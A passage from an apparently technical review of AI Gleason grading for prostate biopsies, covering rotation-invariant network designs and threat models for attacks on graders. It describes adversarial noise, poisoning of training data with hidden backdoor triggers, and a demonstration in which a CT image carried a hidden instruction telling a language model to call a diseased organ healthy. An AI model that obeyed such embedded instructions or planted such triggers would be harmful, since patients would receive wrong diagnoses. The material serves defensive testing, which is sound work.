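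The step from pattern 4 to pattern 5 can matter even more. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders give the example of a biopsy with 96% pattern 3 and 4% poorly formed cords that could be either pattern 4 or pattern 5. If the cords are called pattern 4, the man is in grade group 2 and may qualify for surveillance, but if they are called pattern 5, he is in grade group 4 and needs treatment. A rotation that flips those few patches therefore changes his treatment. The same review describes a continuous alternative, the IQ-Gleason score, which runs from 0 to 117.5 and would be 4 in the first case and 14 in the second. A system that also reported this score would show that little had changed.

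Software that looks for cribriform growth has a similar problem. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders note that even one convincing cribriform gland is a sign of aggressive disease, and the PRIAS surveillance programme excludes men with any cribriform growth. A change in the predicted class of one patch could therefore end a man's surveillance if the software reported cribriform growth and the pathologist accepted the finding.

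An attention-based grader has no explicit rule of this kind, but it can learn to behave similarly. If one patch receives 60% of the weight and rotation shifts its embedding, the slide's embedding moves 60% as far, and the other patches cannot cancel much of that movement. Rotation may also change the weight, because the grader computes it from the patch's embedding.

Rotation averaging would make each of these systems give the same grade in all eight orientations, but that grade could still be wrong. To check whether a grader needs averaging, the tester can turn every patch of a core the same way, run the complete system, and repeat for all eight views. The result is the share of cores whose grade group changes between views, with separate figures for cores that are entirely pattern 3 and for cores with only a few patches of a higher pattern.

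## Training and designing networks to ignore orientation

Rotation averaging makes a trained classifier stable, but the classifier has to run eight times on each patch. Developers can also make a network stable by training it on rotated and mirrored patches, or by designing its filters so that rotating a patch cannot change the output.

### Training on rotated patches

Most developers use rotation augmentation. Each time the training software draws a patch, it picks one of the eight views at random and keeps the pathologist's label, so the network is penalised if it assigns a gland to pattern 3 in one view and pattern 4 in another. *TAP-Path* (2026) describes a typical example, in which a classifier of 32 cancer types built on the foundation model Virchow2 is trained with random reflections, quarter turns and mild changes in contrast and brightness, then tested on unaltered patches.

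Foundation models can also learn to ignore orientation without labels. Their pretraining usually makes several altered versions of a patch and rewards the network for giving them matching embeddings. If the alterations include rotations, the embeddings should change less when a patch is rotated. Among the twelve models that Elphick and colleagues compared, PathDino preserved each patch's nearest neighbours best under rotation and Virchow worst. *Rotation-Agnostic Image Representation Learning for Digital Pathology* (2023) introduced PathDino, a transformer with 9 million weights, trained on patches rotated through the full 360 degrees. Virchow has 632 million weights, so size alone doesn't produce invariance, though the two models differ in many other ways.

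Augmentation does not guarantee that a network will ignore orientation, because the network can learn to give all eight views of each training patch the same label and still label the views of a new patch differently. Vigueras-Guillén, Lasenby and Seeliger (2021), in *Rotaflip*, measured this on PatchCamelyon, a public set of 327,680 lymph node patches labelled as tumour or normal. For each patch they took the share of the eight views that received the most common label, then averaged over patches. For a convolutional network with 7 million weights, the average was 93.78% without augmentation and 97.81% with it.

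The remaining 2.19% understates the share of unstable patches. A patch loses 12.5 points if one of its eight views is classified differently from the rest and 50 points if the views split evenly, so between 4% and 18% of patches had at least one view in the minority class.

Augmentation also needs enough data. Chen and colleagues retrained six general-purpose networks on augmented pathology patches, then measured how much rotation averaging still helped. A smaller gain suggests that the network had already learned some of the invariance. The gain shrank 2.5-fold with 190,000 training patches and 2.3-fold with 100,000 stain-normalised patches, but it did not shrink on the polyp task, which had only 2,175. The tasks differ in more than size, so these results do not establish how many patches a team needs. But a team with a few thousand hand-labelled Gleason patches, about as many as in PANDA-PLUS-Bench,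 has a dataset closer in size to the polyp task's.

Another limitation of augmentation is that it rotates the whole patch at once, while the glands inside the patch lie at different angles. The network has to learn from examples that two fused glands at different angles in the same patch are the same kind of structure. It typically does so by learning several rotated copies of the same filter, which uses up weights that could have detected something else.

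### How a group convolution works

Cohen and Welling's group convolution builds rotated copies of each filter into the network. The network learns one version of the filter, and the software generates the others. The "group" is the set of rotations the network must handle, such as the four quarter turns.

The first layer applies each filter in all four orientations and keeps the four results separate. For a patch f and a filter ψ, the result at position t and rotation r is

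F(t, r) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(r⁻¹(y − t))

The output therefore has an orientation channel as well as a position. The table shows the responses of the earlier edge filter, with rows of −1, 0, 1, beside an edge before and after the patch is rotated 90° anticlockwise. The network replaces negative responses with zero.

| Patch | Filter at 0° | Filter at 90° | Filter at 180° | Filter at 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
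| Dark left, bright right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dark bottom, bright top | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When the patch rotates, the response moves one place along the orientation channel instead of disappearing, and the response map rotates with the patch, so the layer is equivariant.

Later layers take these maps as input, so their filters have weights for every combination of position and orientation:

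F′(t, r) = Σ_s Σ_y F(y, s) ψ′(r⁻¹(y − t), r⁻¹s)

The layer produces its own four orientations by rotating each filter in the plane and shifting its orientation weights by one place per quarter turn, which lets the network recognise arrangements of edges. A well-formed gland has a bright opening and a dark rim, so brightness rises to the right at the left side of the rim, upwards at the bottom, to the left at the right side and downwards at the top. A filter with positive weights at those four combinations of position and direction responds strongly to a closed ring. Another filter could respond to a rim with a gap, and the layer would detect the gap on any of the four sides.

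In its last step, the network discards orientation by taking the average or maximum over the orientation channels and then over all positions. Turning the image by 90 degrees only reorders the numbers it combines, so the classifier receives the same values and gives the same answer. Software that outlines tumours pools over orientation but keeps the positions. If the network also handles mirror images, it has eight orientation channels instead of four.

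### Which angles are exact

Quarter turns and reflections move every weight of a square filter exactly onto a grid position, so the filter loses no information. Whether the whole network ignores these changes in orientation also depends on its other layers. For example, a layer that takes the maximum of each 2 by 2 block in a 5 by 5 map covers only four rows and columns, so it ignores the last row and column. If the map is rotated by a half turn, the layer ignores the original first row and column instead, and its output can contain different values.

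The equivariant network that Chen and colleagues built as a reference may be slightly sensitive to orientation. Averaging predictions over the eight views would not change the results of an exactly invariant network, but it changed this network's balanced accuracy by up to 0.18 points on some datasets. Rounding could also explain the difference. A developer who claims that a network is guaranteed to be invariant should show that its scores for the eight views match to within rounding error.

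At other angles, the rotated weights fall between positions on the grid. Lafarge and colleagues interpolated them to build networks with 8 or 16 orientations, in steps of 45 or 22.5 degrees. They attribute the remaining variation to this interpolation and to the layers that shrink the maps. The exact angles depend on the grid. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, built a transformer with hexagonal tiles that follows turns of 60 degrees.

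### The first tests on pathology images

*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (Veeling, Linmans and colleagues, 2018) introduced the PatchCamelyon dataset to compare group convolution with ordinary convolution. The table gives the paper's results on this dataset. "Maps" is the number of feature maps each layer produces, counting every orientation.

| Network | Maps | Weights | Accuracy | AUROC |
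|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns and reflections built in | 64 | 119,000 | 89.8% | 0.963 |
| The same, smaller | 24 | 19,000 | 89.3% | 0.958 |
| Quarter turns only | 48 | 125,000 | 89.0% | 0.945 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 24 | 128,000 | 88.1% | 0.951 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation, larger | 64 | 902,000 | 87.2% | 0.946 |
| Ordinary, no augmentation | 24 | 128,000 | 87.6% | 0.955 |

The equivariant network with 19,000 weights outperformed an ordinary one with 902,000, even though the ordinary one was trained on rotated and mirrored patches. Building in reflections seems to matter too, because the version with only quarter turns built in had the lowest AUROC in the table. The differences are one or two points, and the table has no margins of error.

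Veeling and colleagues also trained both kinds of network to locate tumours on whole lymph node slides, using all, a half, a quarter or an eighth of the training slides. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how many tumours a system finds at fixed numbers of false alarms per slide. With all the slides, the equivariant network scored 84.0 and the ordinary one, trained with augmentation, scored 81.7. With an eighth of the slides, the scores were 60.7 and 55.4. Veeling and colleagues conclude that the equivariant network's advantage grows as data become scarce, but it was only about 1.5 points at a half and a quarter of the slides, and the margins of error overlap at every size.

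Lafarge and colleagues compared networks with 1, 4, 8 or 16 orientations and roughly the same number of weights. All of them, including the ordinary networks with one orientation, trained on randomly rotated patches. Going from one orientation to eight raised F1 from 0.556 to 0.626 for finding dividing cells in breast cancer, and from 0.754 to 0.771 for outlining cell nuclei. On PatchCamelyon, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.2%. Even networks with four orientations did better than the ordinary network with rotation averaging. Sixteen orientations did worse than eight, probably because the limit on weights left too few different filters.

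The nuclei came from breast, liver, kidney and prostate, with six images per organ. The test set included only two prostate images, and the score pools all four organs, so it gives little evidence about performance on prostate tissue and none about Gleason patterns.

Lafarge and colleagues' test with less data favours equivariance more clearly than Veeling's. On PatchCamelyon, networks with four or eight orientations trained on a quarter of the patches did better than the ordinary network trained on all of them, even though the ordinary network also used rotation averaging. Training the ordinary network on more than a quarter of the patches did not improve it further. However, it was very small, with about 89,000 weights, and Lafarge and colleagues left larger networks for later work.

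### Vision transformers

A transformer needs changes in more places than a convolutional network, because both its first layer and its position codes depend on orientation.

*Equi-ViT*, from a group at Yale, changes only the first layer, using ring filters in which all weights at the same distance from the centre are equal. These filters stay the same when rotated by nearly any angle, so they need no orientation channels and add almost no computation. But a single ring filter cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one.

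The Yale group trained each network on 100,000 colorectal patches of nine tissue types, without augmentation. They tested it on 7,180 other patches, first upright and then rotated in steps of 10 degrees.

| Network | Weights | Upright | Average over angles | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 85 million | 88.2% | 83.1% | 6.9 |
| Equi-ViT | 86 million | 87.0% | 86.8% | 0.6 |
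| Ordinary convolutional network | 11.2 million | 93.7% | 87.3% | 5.1 |
| Group convolutional network | 10.8 million | 93.8% | 92.5% | 3.5 |
| Convolutional network with ring filters | 3.9 million | 95.6% | 95.2% | 0.2 |

Equi-ViT's accuracy was almost the same at every angle, though it lost 1.2 points on upright patches. The small convolutional network with ring filters scored more than eight points higher, which the Yale group attributes to the transformer's need for more training data. Equi-ViT's stable result came from a first layer with two ring filters in sequence. With a single large ring filter instead, accuracy averaged 74.3% with a standard deviation of 7.4, no steadier than the standard transformer.

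No network in this comparison was trained on rotated patches, so the result does not show that Equi-ViT would beat a standard transformer trained with them, as is usual. How much a standard transformer loses under rotation also evidently depends on how it is trained. In an earlier experiment by the same group on the same patches, one scored 88.4% with the patches upright but only 71.8% with them rotated.

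Equi-ViT keeps the standard position codes, so it does not strictly guarantee equivariance. *REViT* (2026) removes these codes and uses convolutions to supply position information, which makes every layer equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. Zaheer, Holston and Park report that it performs better on PatchCamelyon than earlier equivariant designs, including group convolutional networks.

Equivariance could also reduce the computation that large transformers need. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) sort the numbers that represent each tile by how they change under the eight rotations and reflections. An ordinary layer needs 64 multiplications to connect eight numbers to eight others. Once the numbers are sorted, an equivariant layer needs only 12, because its other connections must be zero. Their largest networks matched standard ones on everyday photographs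 with about 40% less computation. One of their two training methods was DINOv2, which most pathology foundation models also use, so a developer could try the design on tissue, but would have to pretrain a new model from scratch.

### A test on prostate tissue

The same Yale researchers applied ring filters to prostate cancer in *Equivariant Imaging Biomarkers for Robust Unsupervised Segmentation of Histopathology* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025). They trained three convolutional networks on colorectal patches, again without augmentation. They then used the networks to extract features at each point of prostate tissue microarray images, which came from 50 patients in a public Gleason grading challenge. Software sorted the points into three clusters without using Gleason labels.

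One study rotated each image in steps of 30 degrees and checked whether each point stayed in the same cluster. When the clusters were fitted on 25 patients and tested on the other 25, agreement between rotations (kappa) was 0.90 with ring filters, 0.85 with a group convolutional network and 0.82 with an ordinary one. When the clusters were fitted on each test image separately, the group convolutional network (0.80) did no better than the ordinary one (0.82). Eight of the twelve angles were not quarter turns, and group convolution handles those only approximately.

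This kappa measures consistency, and clusters can be consistent without matching Gleason patterns. To check whether they matched, Chen, Du and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on pathologists' labels and compared its map with the pathologists' map. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91 with ring filters and 0.83 with the ordinary network. But they took the classifier's training points from the same test images it then labelled. Because of this data leakage, the 0.91 does not estimate accuracy on new patients.

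Ring filters ignore direction, so they may represent shape less well. This could matter for Gleason grading because patterns 3 and 4 differ in the shape of their glands. The colorectal results suggest that the loss is small when classifying tissue types, but a developer would need to measure it on patches near the boundary between patterns 3 and 4.

### Cost and pretrained models

Equivariant designs reduce the number of weights but not always the computation. Suppose an ordinary layer has M input maps, M output maps and filters of n by n pixels. It has M²n² weights and makes M²n² multiplications per pixel. A group convolution with eight orientations and the same M maps shares each weight among eight filters, so it has M²n²/8 weights but makes the same number of multiplications. If it is enlarged to have as many weights as the ordinary layer, it makes eight times as many multiplications,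 the same as rotation averaging.

Veeling and colleagues' smaller network is therefore more interesting for a team with limited computing power. It had as many maps as the ordinary network, so it took roughly the same computation to run, but it was 1.2 points more accurate and needed no averaging. Training may take more memory, however. In the Yale comparison, the group convolutional network used 20.9 gigabytes during training and the ordinary one used 3.4, though the two also differed in layout.

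| Method | Quarter turns and reflections | Other angles | Cost in use | Works with existing pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation augmentation | Usually stable, no guarantee | Better if training includes them | One run | Yes, by further training |
| Rotation averaging | Guaranteed | No guarantee | Eight runs | Yes |
| Group convolution | Guaranteed if every layer respects the symmetry | Approximate | One ordinary run or up to eight, depending on size | No |
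| Ring filters throughout | Close to exact | Close to exact | About one run | No |
| Fully equivariant transformer | Guaranteed if every layer respects the symmetry | Approximate | Depends on the design, possibly less than one ordinary run | No |

Many teams will choose on the basis of the last column. A pretrained network's weights do not fit a layer that shares weights across orientations, so a team that uses an equivariant design loses what the pretrained network learned from millions of patches. Chen, Foit and colleagues trained their equivariant network of 12 million weights from scratch. On stain-normalised colorectal tissue it scored 94.3%, about the same as the foundation models' average of 94.0%. Without stain normalisation it scored 72.6%, while the foundation models averaged 86.9%. The comparison is loose because the networks differ in size and training, but built-in rotation equivariance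 evidently does not protect against a new stain.

### If the team has a small convolutional network

A team training its own network of up to a few million weights should first try group convolution with quarter turns and reflections. The team would lose no pretrained weights by switching, and networks of this size produced the gains in the lymph node and breast experiments. The new network should have the same number of feature maps as the current one, so that the computation needed to run it stays about the same.

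Augmenting with quarter turns is then pointless, because all eight views already give the same output. The team should still vary stain, brightness and focus in training, and may add rotations by other angles, cropping each patch from a larger square to avoid black corners. Before relying on the symmetry, it should run all eight views of a few hundred patches through the network and compare the raw scores. Any difference beyond rounding error suggests that a layer breaks the symmetry, often one that downsamples a feature map with an odd number of rows.

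A network designed to ignore orientation should be compared with an ordinary network trained on rotated patches, using patients that neither network has seen and reporting results for patterns 3 and 4 separately. If the ordinary network does as well, the team can keep it and average its predictions over the eight views. Running a network this small eight times may take very little computing time.

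### If the team uses a foundation model

Here the team should keep the model and make the parts around it stable. The team should first ask the developer whether pretraining included reflections and rotations, and at which angles.

The team can then train its classifier on the embeddings of all eight views of each training patch. Chen, Foit and colleagues trained theirs on a single view, so it could not learn which numbers in the embedding change with rotation. Training on all eight requires running the foundation model on every view of the training patches once, but adds no computation when grading a new slide. None of these studies measured the benefit, so the team should compare flip rates between patterns 3 and 4 with and without it. Further training of the foundation model itself on rotated patches makes sense only with a large labelled set, since the polyp task suggests that about 2,000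 patches are too few.

If the laboratory requires the same grade in all eight orientations, the team should average the eight embeddings of each patch and pass the average to the next stage. With a single-layer classifier, this gives the same result as averaging the raw scores. It also works for attention-based grading, because the second network computes its weights from embeddings that no longer depend on orientation. The grade for the whole slide then stays the same, provided that the patches cover the same squares of tissue in every orientation and the second network does not encode each patch's position.

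## Deciding which attacks on a grading system to test

To attack a grading system, someone needs a motive, a way to reach the images or the model, and some idea of how the system works. A tester should decide who the attacker could be before measuring anything, because a clinic that profits from surgery and a stranger who breaks into the network would attack in different ways. Security engineers call a description of the attacker's motive, access and knowledge a threat model.

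### From scanner to report

The scanner saves each slide as an image file and sends it over the hospital's network to an archive. Other software passes the file to an analysis server, which may belong to the hospital or to the company that sells the grader. The server returns a grade, usually with a map of suspicious areas, and the pathologist signs a report in the laboratory's record system. These links sometimes fail without an attack. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, which covers 1,613 cases at three English hospitals, excluded 14 further cases because the AI or its connection was unavailable or the slides were missing.

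| Point in the chain | What someone could change | Who already has access |
|---|---|---|
| Before scanning | Choice of tissue section, its angle, marks on the glass | Laboratory staff |
| Scanner | Settings, or the file as the scanner writes it | Operators, service engineers |
| Archive | The stored image, by editing or swapping it | Archive administrators |
| Network | The image on its way to the server | Network administrators |
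| Analysis server | The model's weights or its thresholds | The vendor, hospital IT staff |
| Report | The grade itself | Pathologists, records staff |
| Before installation | Training slides, their labels, or a pretrained model | Contributing hospitals, the developer |

An attacker with access to the server may be able to cause false upgrades without altering an image. In the earlier example of a pure pattern 3 core, lowering the minimum number of pattern 4 patches from five to one would raise the chance of a false upgrade from about 0.3% to 63%.

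An attacker who acts before a slide is scanned may not need a computer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical eye doctor who fixes a specially designed sticker to the camera lens so that the software reads every photograph as diseased. A mark on a slide scanner's optics might cause the same error with biopsies, but the paper's experiments did not include tissue slides.

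### What the attacker knows and wants

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023) defines a white-box attack as one that needs access to the model, including its structure, training data or parameters. A black-box attacker has none of this access, but can send the system many images and learn from its outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that images that fool the substitute also fool the target. An attacker can learn more from a grader that shows a probability for every patch than from one that shows only the grade group.

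Many Gleason graders fall between the white-box and black-box definitions. If a developer builds on a foundation model whose weights are public, an outsider lacks only the small classifier on top. Finlayson and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018, when most medical image classifiers started from the same few pretrained networks. Their white-box attacks made eye, chest and skin classifiers wrong on every image, and their black-box attacks reduced accuracy to between 0.01% and 37.9%.

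An attacker may want to change one patient's grade, which requires control over the direction of the error. Someone after money may prefer to raise the grades of many borderline cores slightly, since no single case would look strange. An attacker may also want to make the grades so useless that the laboratory stops relying on them, though someone who can reach the server could more easily switch it off.

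### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attack can also take place before the system is used on patients. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* separates evasion attacks, which alter images when the model is in use, from data poisoning, which corrupts the images or labels the model learns from. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the model learns to give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever a hidden trigger appears in the image, and otherwise behaves normally.

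Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, shows that a backdoor attack can work with few poisoned images. He trained a network to classify chest X-rays, 28 pixels wide, as normal or pneumonia. In 1% of the 4,708 training images, or about 47, he drew a white three-by-three-pixel square near a corner and changed the label from pneumonia to normal. The network then classified 98.9% of new pneumonia images as normal if they carried the square, compared with 2.9% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on images without the square was 86.9%, against 86.6% without poisoning, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the trigger.

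Existing detection methods look for a small, unusual group of images within each class. They worked well on the X-rays. On a set of everyday photographs with 10% poisoning, one method flagged nothing, though the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. This was probably because 5,000 poisoned images had joined a class of 5,000 genuine ones, and the software did not flag any group larger than 35% of its class. Gleason pattern 5 could cause the same problem because it is rare. In a training set of 20,000 patches with 200 of pattern 5, an attacker who poisons only 1% and labels them pattern 5 would supply half the class.

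To use a hidden trigger, an attacker needs access to the training data and later to a patient's slide, where the mark must be placed. Poisoning without a trigger requires access only to the training data. For example, relabelling borderline pattern 3 patches as pattern 4 would shift later grades upwards. Pathologists already disagree about such patches, so the false labels would look like ordinary differences of opinion.

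Federated learning gives more people access to a model's training. Each hospital trains on its own slides and sends only model updates, so the other hospitals never see the data behind them. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* treats federated learning as a separate risk because a single malicious participant can corrupt the shared model.

### Who would gain

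Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) give the best-known account of motives for attacking medical machine learning, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. They start from American billing, where doctors want to maximise payments and insurers, who want to minimise them, increasingly use machine learning to check claims. Many doctors already bill for a more expensive service than the one they provided. The Endocrine Society also advised doctors on its website to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination of metabolic syndrome and obesity.

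Finlayson and colleagues then imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier calls it melanoma. A fraudulent clinic might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer started checking that each image belonged to the right patient, the clinic could add invisible noise to the genuine image. It could also rotate the photograph until the classifier called the mole melanoma. Rotation is harder to call fraud because a doctor may hold the camera at any angle.

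Prostate grading offers the same opportunities, though neither Finlayson paper discusses it. If an insurer required software to confirm grade group 3 before paying for surgery, a clinic could rescan a borderline core at several angles and submit the scan with the highest grade. An insurer could try to lower grades instead. The 2018 paper describes an insurer that adds noise to mildly positive eye images to pay for fewer operations. A drug company might want lower grades on biopsies taken after treatment, if a regulator accepted software grades as a trial result.

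Some motives for an attack are benign. The 2019 article describes a hypothetical doctor who types particular phrases into a record because an algorithm would otherwise deny a painkiller to a patient who needs it. A urologist who believes a man needs treatment could be tempted to manipulate a grading system for a similar reason.

### Real incidents and demonstrations

Criminals do attack hospitals. Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety* reports that after ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center, clinics across the state closed and staff lost normal access to electronic records. Behrends' *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* describes a phishing email after which a county's health service had to use pen and paper for months. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) says imaging departments are particularly exposed. The attackers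 in these cases shut systems down or locked staff out, and none of the accounts describes anyone altering an image to change a model's diagnosis.

Researchers have staged attacks of that second kind. Behrends describes an abdominal CT scan with a hidden written instruction telling a language model to ignore the disease and call the organ healthy. *Jekyll* (2021) demonstrates the use of generated images to attack medical image diagnosis and gives insurance fraud as a motive. *Ακτινολόγοι προειδοποιούν για πιθανές απάτες με deepfake ακτινογραφίες*, an article on the Greek news site in.gr (2026), reports an experiment with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. The radiologists spotted 41% of the fakes when they did not know the purpose of the study and 75% once they knew that some images were synthetic.

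In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found an advanced adversarial attack in health care. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a successful attack on a borderline biopsy would look like an ordinary misreading. Without known cases, nobody can estimate how often such attacks happen.

### The cost of a raised or lowered grade

A biopsy grade is a more attractive target than the grade of a removed prostate. Nagpal, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Reply*, point out that the biopsy score helps decide whether a man has surgery at all, while the score after surgery only helps predict his outlook and guide any further treatment. The table applies the counting rules to cores of 100 patches. The figures in brackets assume that the software ignores any pattern or cancer covering fewer than five patches.

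| Core before the attack | Grade after the attack | Patches to change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pattern 3 | Grade group 1 to 2 | 1 (5) |
| 100 pattern 3 | Grade group 1 to 4, using pattern 5 | 1 (5) |
| 60 pattern 3, 40 pattern 4 | Grade group 2 to 3 | 11 |
| 49 pattern 3, 51 pattern 4 | Grade group 3 to 2 | 2 |
| 60 pattern 3, 40 pattern 4 | Grade group 2 to 1 | 40 (36) |
| 94 benign, 6 pattern 4 | Cancer to benign | 6 (2) |

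Raising a patient's grade usually takes fewer changes than lowering it. Where doctors base the grade on the worst core, an attacker can raise it by altering any one of the patient's dozen or more cores, but must alter every core that has the higher grade to lower it.

Treatment can change even if the grade group doesn't. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* notes that pathologists now report the percentage of pattern 4 in every core. The guideline's example of a man suitable for surveillance has less than 10% pattern 4, so a core with 8% qualifies. Two more pattern 4 patches would bring that core to 10%, too high to qualify.

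A man whose grade is too high may have surgery or radiation he does not need, with the risks of incontinence and erectile dysfunction that Cornford and colleagues describe. A pathologist would probably discover the mistake after surgery, but only after he had undergone the operation. A man whose grade is too low may miss his best chance of cure. If he is under surveillance, later blood tests and biopsies can still reveal the error, but a man with a false benign result may have no such follow-up.

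A falsely raised grade is therefore the greater danger for a man with low-grade cancer, while a falsely lowered grade is the greater danger for a man with grade group 4 or 5. The ProtecT trial probably understates the danger of a lowered grade, because most of its participants had low-grade disease. Testers should report success rates for the two directions separately, since a single average would combine very different harms.

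### Should attacks delay clinical use?

People who want developers to deal with attacks before clinical use can argue that the most likely attacker doesn't need to break in. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that anyone who submits images can influence the result without access to the model or the computer that runs it. For example, a clinic that wants an insurer's software to approve an operation cannot edit the insurer's records, but it supplies the image. An altered image also leaves less evidence than a false report. An auditor can see the conflict if a clinic claims grade group 3 when the software recorded grade group 1, but if the clinic alters the image so that the software records grade group 3, the record matches the claim.

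This argument is stronger for Gleason grading because so many cores are borderline. An attacker could alter only those, and a reviewer who disagreed with the result could not easily prove it wrong. Hospital software is also slow to change, so a weakness installed today could last for years. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a disease coding system published in 1978. Tamang notes that guidance from an American coalition of more than 400 health care organisations already lists model poisoning and adversarial attacks among the threats that need dedicated defences. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, warn that radiologists may be unable to see such attacks.

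The sceptics reply that an intruder with access to the hospital's files could open the report and type a different grade, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A more robust classifier would not prevent this. Sam Finlayson, lead author of the two papers, makes some of the best arguments on this side. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), he wrote that attacks were "nowhere close" to his biggest concern about medical machine learning. He was more concerned about changes in patients and data, misleading shortcuts, bias and overdiagnosis. He thought people were unlikely to use attacks to hurt patients, since the means to hack pacemakers had existed for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to do it.

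Waiting may also have advantages. The 2019 article acknowledges that early rules could lock hospitals into wrong assumptions about attackers, and that holding back useful algorithms might do more harm than the attacks. Ordinary variation already causes measurable errors, such as the benign American biopsies misclassified as cancer in the PANDA study.

The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind. The sceptics are right that testing the classifier with noise adds little if the attacker is an intruder who controls the hospital's systems. But adding noise is the most practical attack for someone who supplies images to software he doesn't control. Whether this attack is worth testing on a particular grader depends on whether the grader's output decides anything the image's supplier cares about, such as a payment. Finlayson found no insurer or regulator using image classifiers for approvals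 in 2019, but a tester needs to check that again for the intended use.

### Whether pathologists catch wrong grades

The sceptics also argue that a pathologist looks at the slide and would reject a wrong grade. *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* gives this some support. In that study, 14 observers graded 160 biopsies with and without AI. With AI, their quadratic kappa with an expert reference rose from 0.799 to 0.872. As a group, they also did better with AI than the AI did alone, so they must have overruled at least some of its mistakes.

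The English hospitals had pathologists record their own grade before they saw the software's. In the 386 cases reported this way, the AI and the discussion it prompted led to changes in 21 reports, and five of those changes could have affected treatment. One man's grade group rose from 2 to 3, and he lost the option of surveillance and had his prostate removed. Of the 19 changes to a grade group, 10 ended in a grade different from the AI's, so the pathologists were not simply copying it.

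That procedure included a second opinion on most serious disagreements, covering more than a third of the cases. It took so much time that the third hospital stopped after 11 cases. In the study's final phase, pathologists could look at the AI's output at any time, and second opinions on disagreements were no longer required. The researchers measured the software against the final diagnosis, which the software had helped to produce, so that phase cannot show how many wrong grades the pathologists accepted.

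The pathologists also ordered fewer of the special stains that help settle doubtful cases. At the first hospital, the share of cases in which they requested these stains fell from 38.9% to 24.1%. This saves time if the AI is right, but it removes a check that could expose a false benign result. In the survey at the end of the study, the pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function.

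*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) reports a larger effect at two Dutch hospitals. Three specialists changed the grade group in 30 of 182 entries with tumour after they saw the AI's result, and 11 of those changes were between grade groups 1 and 2. Their confidence also rose. The study compared each grade with the same pathologist's unaided grade, so it can't distinguish corrections from new mistakes.

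Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, asked 116 pathologists and students to grade 12 prostate biopsies. Participants were right 92% of the time with AI and 87% without it. Information about the algorithm's accuracy and reasoning did not significantly change how much they relied on it. The result calls for caution because the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group and did not verify credentials, as CAP Today points out.

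The most direct measurement of misplaced trust comes from a different task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in breast and colorectal tissue. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts do this for 20 patches, first alone and two weeks later with AI. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for genetic testing. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been correct alone gave a wrong answer after following wrong AI advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

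The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in a quarter of them, experts would have abandoned a correct answer in 28% of those cases. Some reversals may have happened by chance, since people's estimates vary between sessions and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a study of head and neck slides, found less harm. Eight pathologists made 920 AI-assisted reviews, 312 of them of carcinoma slides, and missed the diagnosis 35 times. The model was also wrong in 19 of those 35 reviews, but the pathologist had found the cancer without it in only five of the 19. All 19 involved the same six cases, on which the model had low confidence. A low-confidence warning might have helped with those cases, but it would not protect against an attack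 that makes the model confident. In the 2019 article, noise made a classifier call a benign mole malignant with 100% confidence.

None of these experiments used deliberately altered slides. A laboratory could test how well its pathologists' review protects against attacks by giving them cores with some deliberately wrong AI grades, half too high and half too low, and counting how many of the wrong grades they accept. The test should follow the laboratory's normal workflow and include borderline cores, because an attacker would choose those.

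### Choosing the attacks

A tester can now match each plausible attacker to a test. White-box attacks are worth testing even if outsiders cannot obtain the weights, because they show how badly the classifier could fail if the weights leaked.

| Attacker | Likely method | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic or company that supplies the slides and gains from the grade | Favourable rescans, or noise on borderline cores | Highest and lowest grade across permitted rescans, then black-box and white-box noise in both directions |
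| Contributor of training data | False labels or a hidden trigger | Second reading of a sample of labels, and a search for unusual groups within each class |
| Insider at the vendor or on the server | Changed weights or thresholds | A fixed set of cores whose grades should stay the same |
| Intruder who can edit reports | A different grade typed into the record | None on the classifier, because the weakness is in access to the records |

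## Measuring how adversarial noise affects a convolutional classifier

A clinic that gains from a higher grade could rescan a borderline core or alter the image file with adversarial noise, a small change that an attacker computes from the model. Two research groups have measured how much such noise degrades tissue classifiers, one on breast tissue and the other on kidney and stomach cancer. Neither tested Gleason grading, so applying their results to the prostate requires knowing how the noise works and how large it was.

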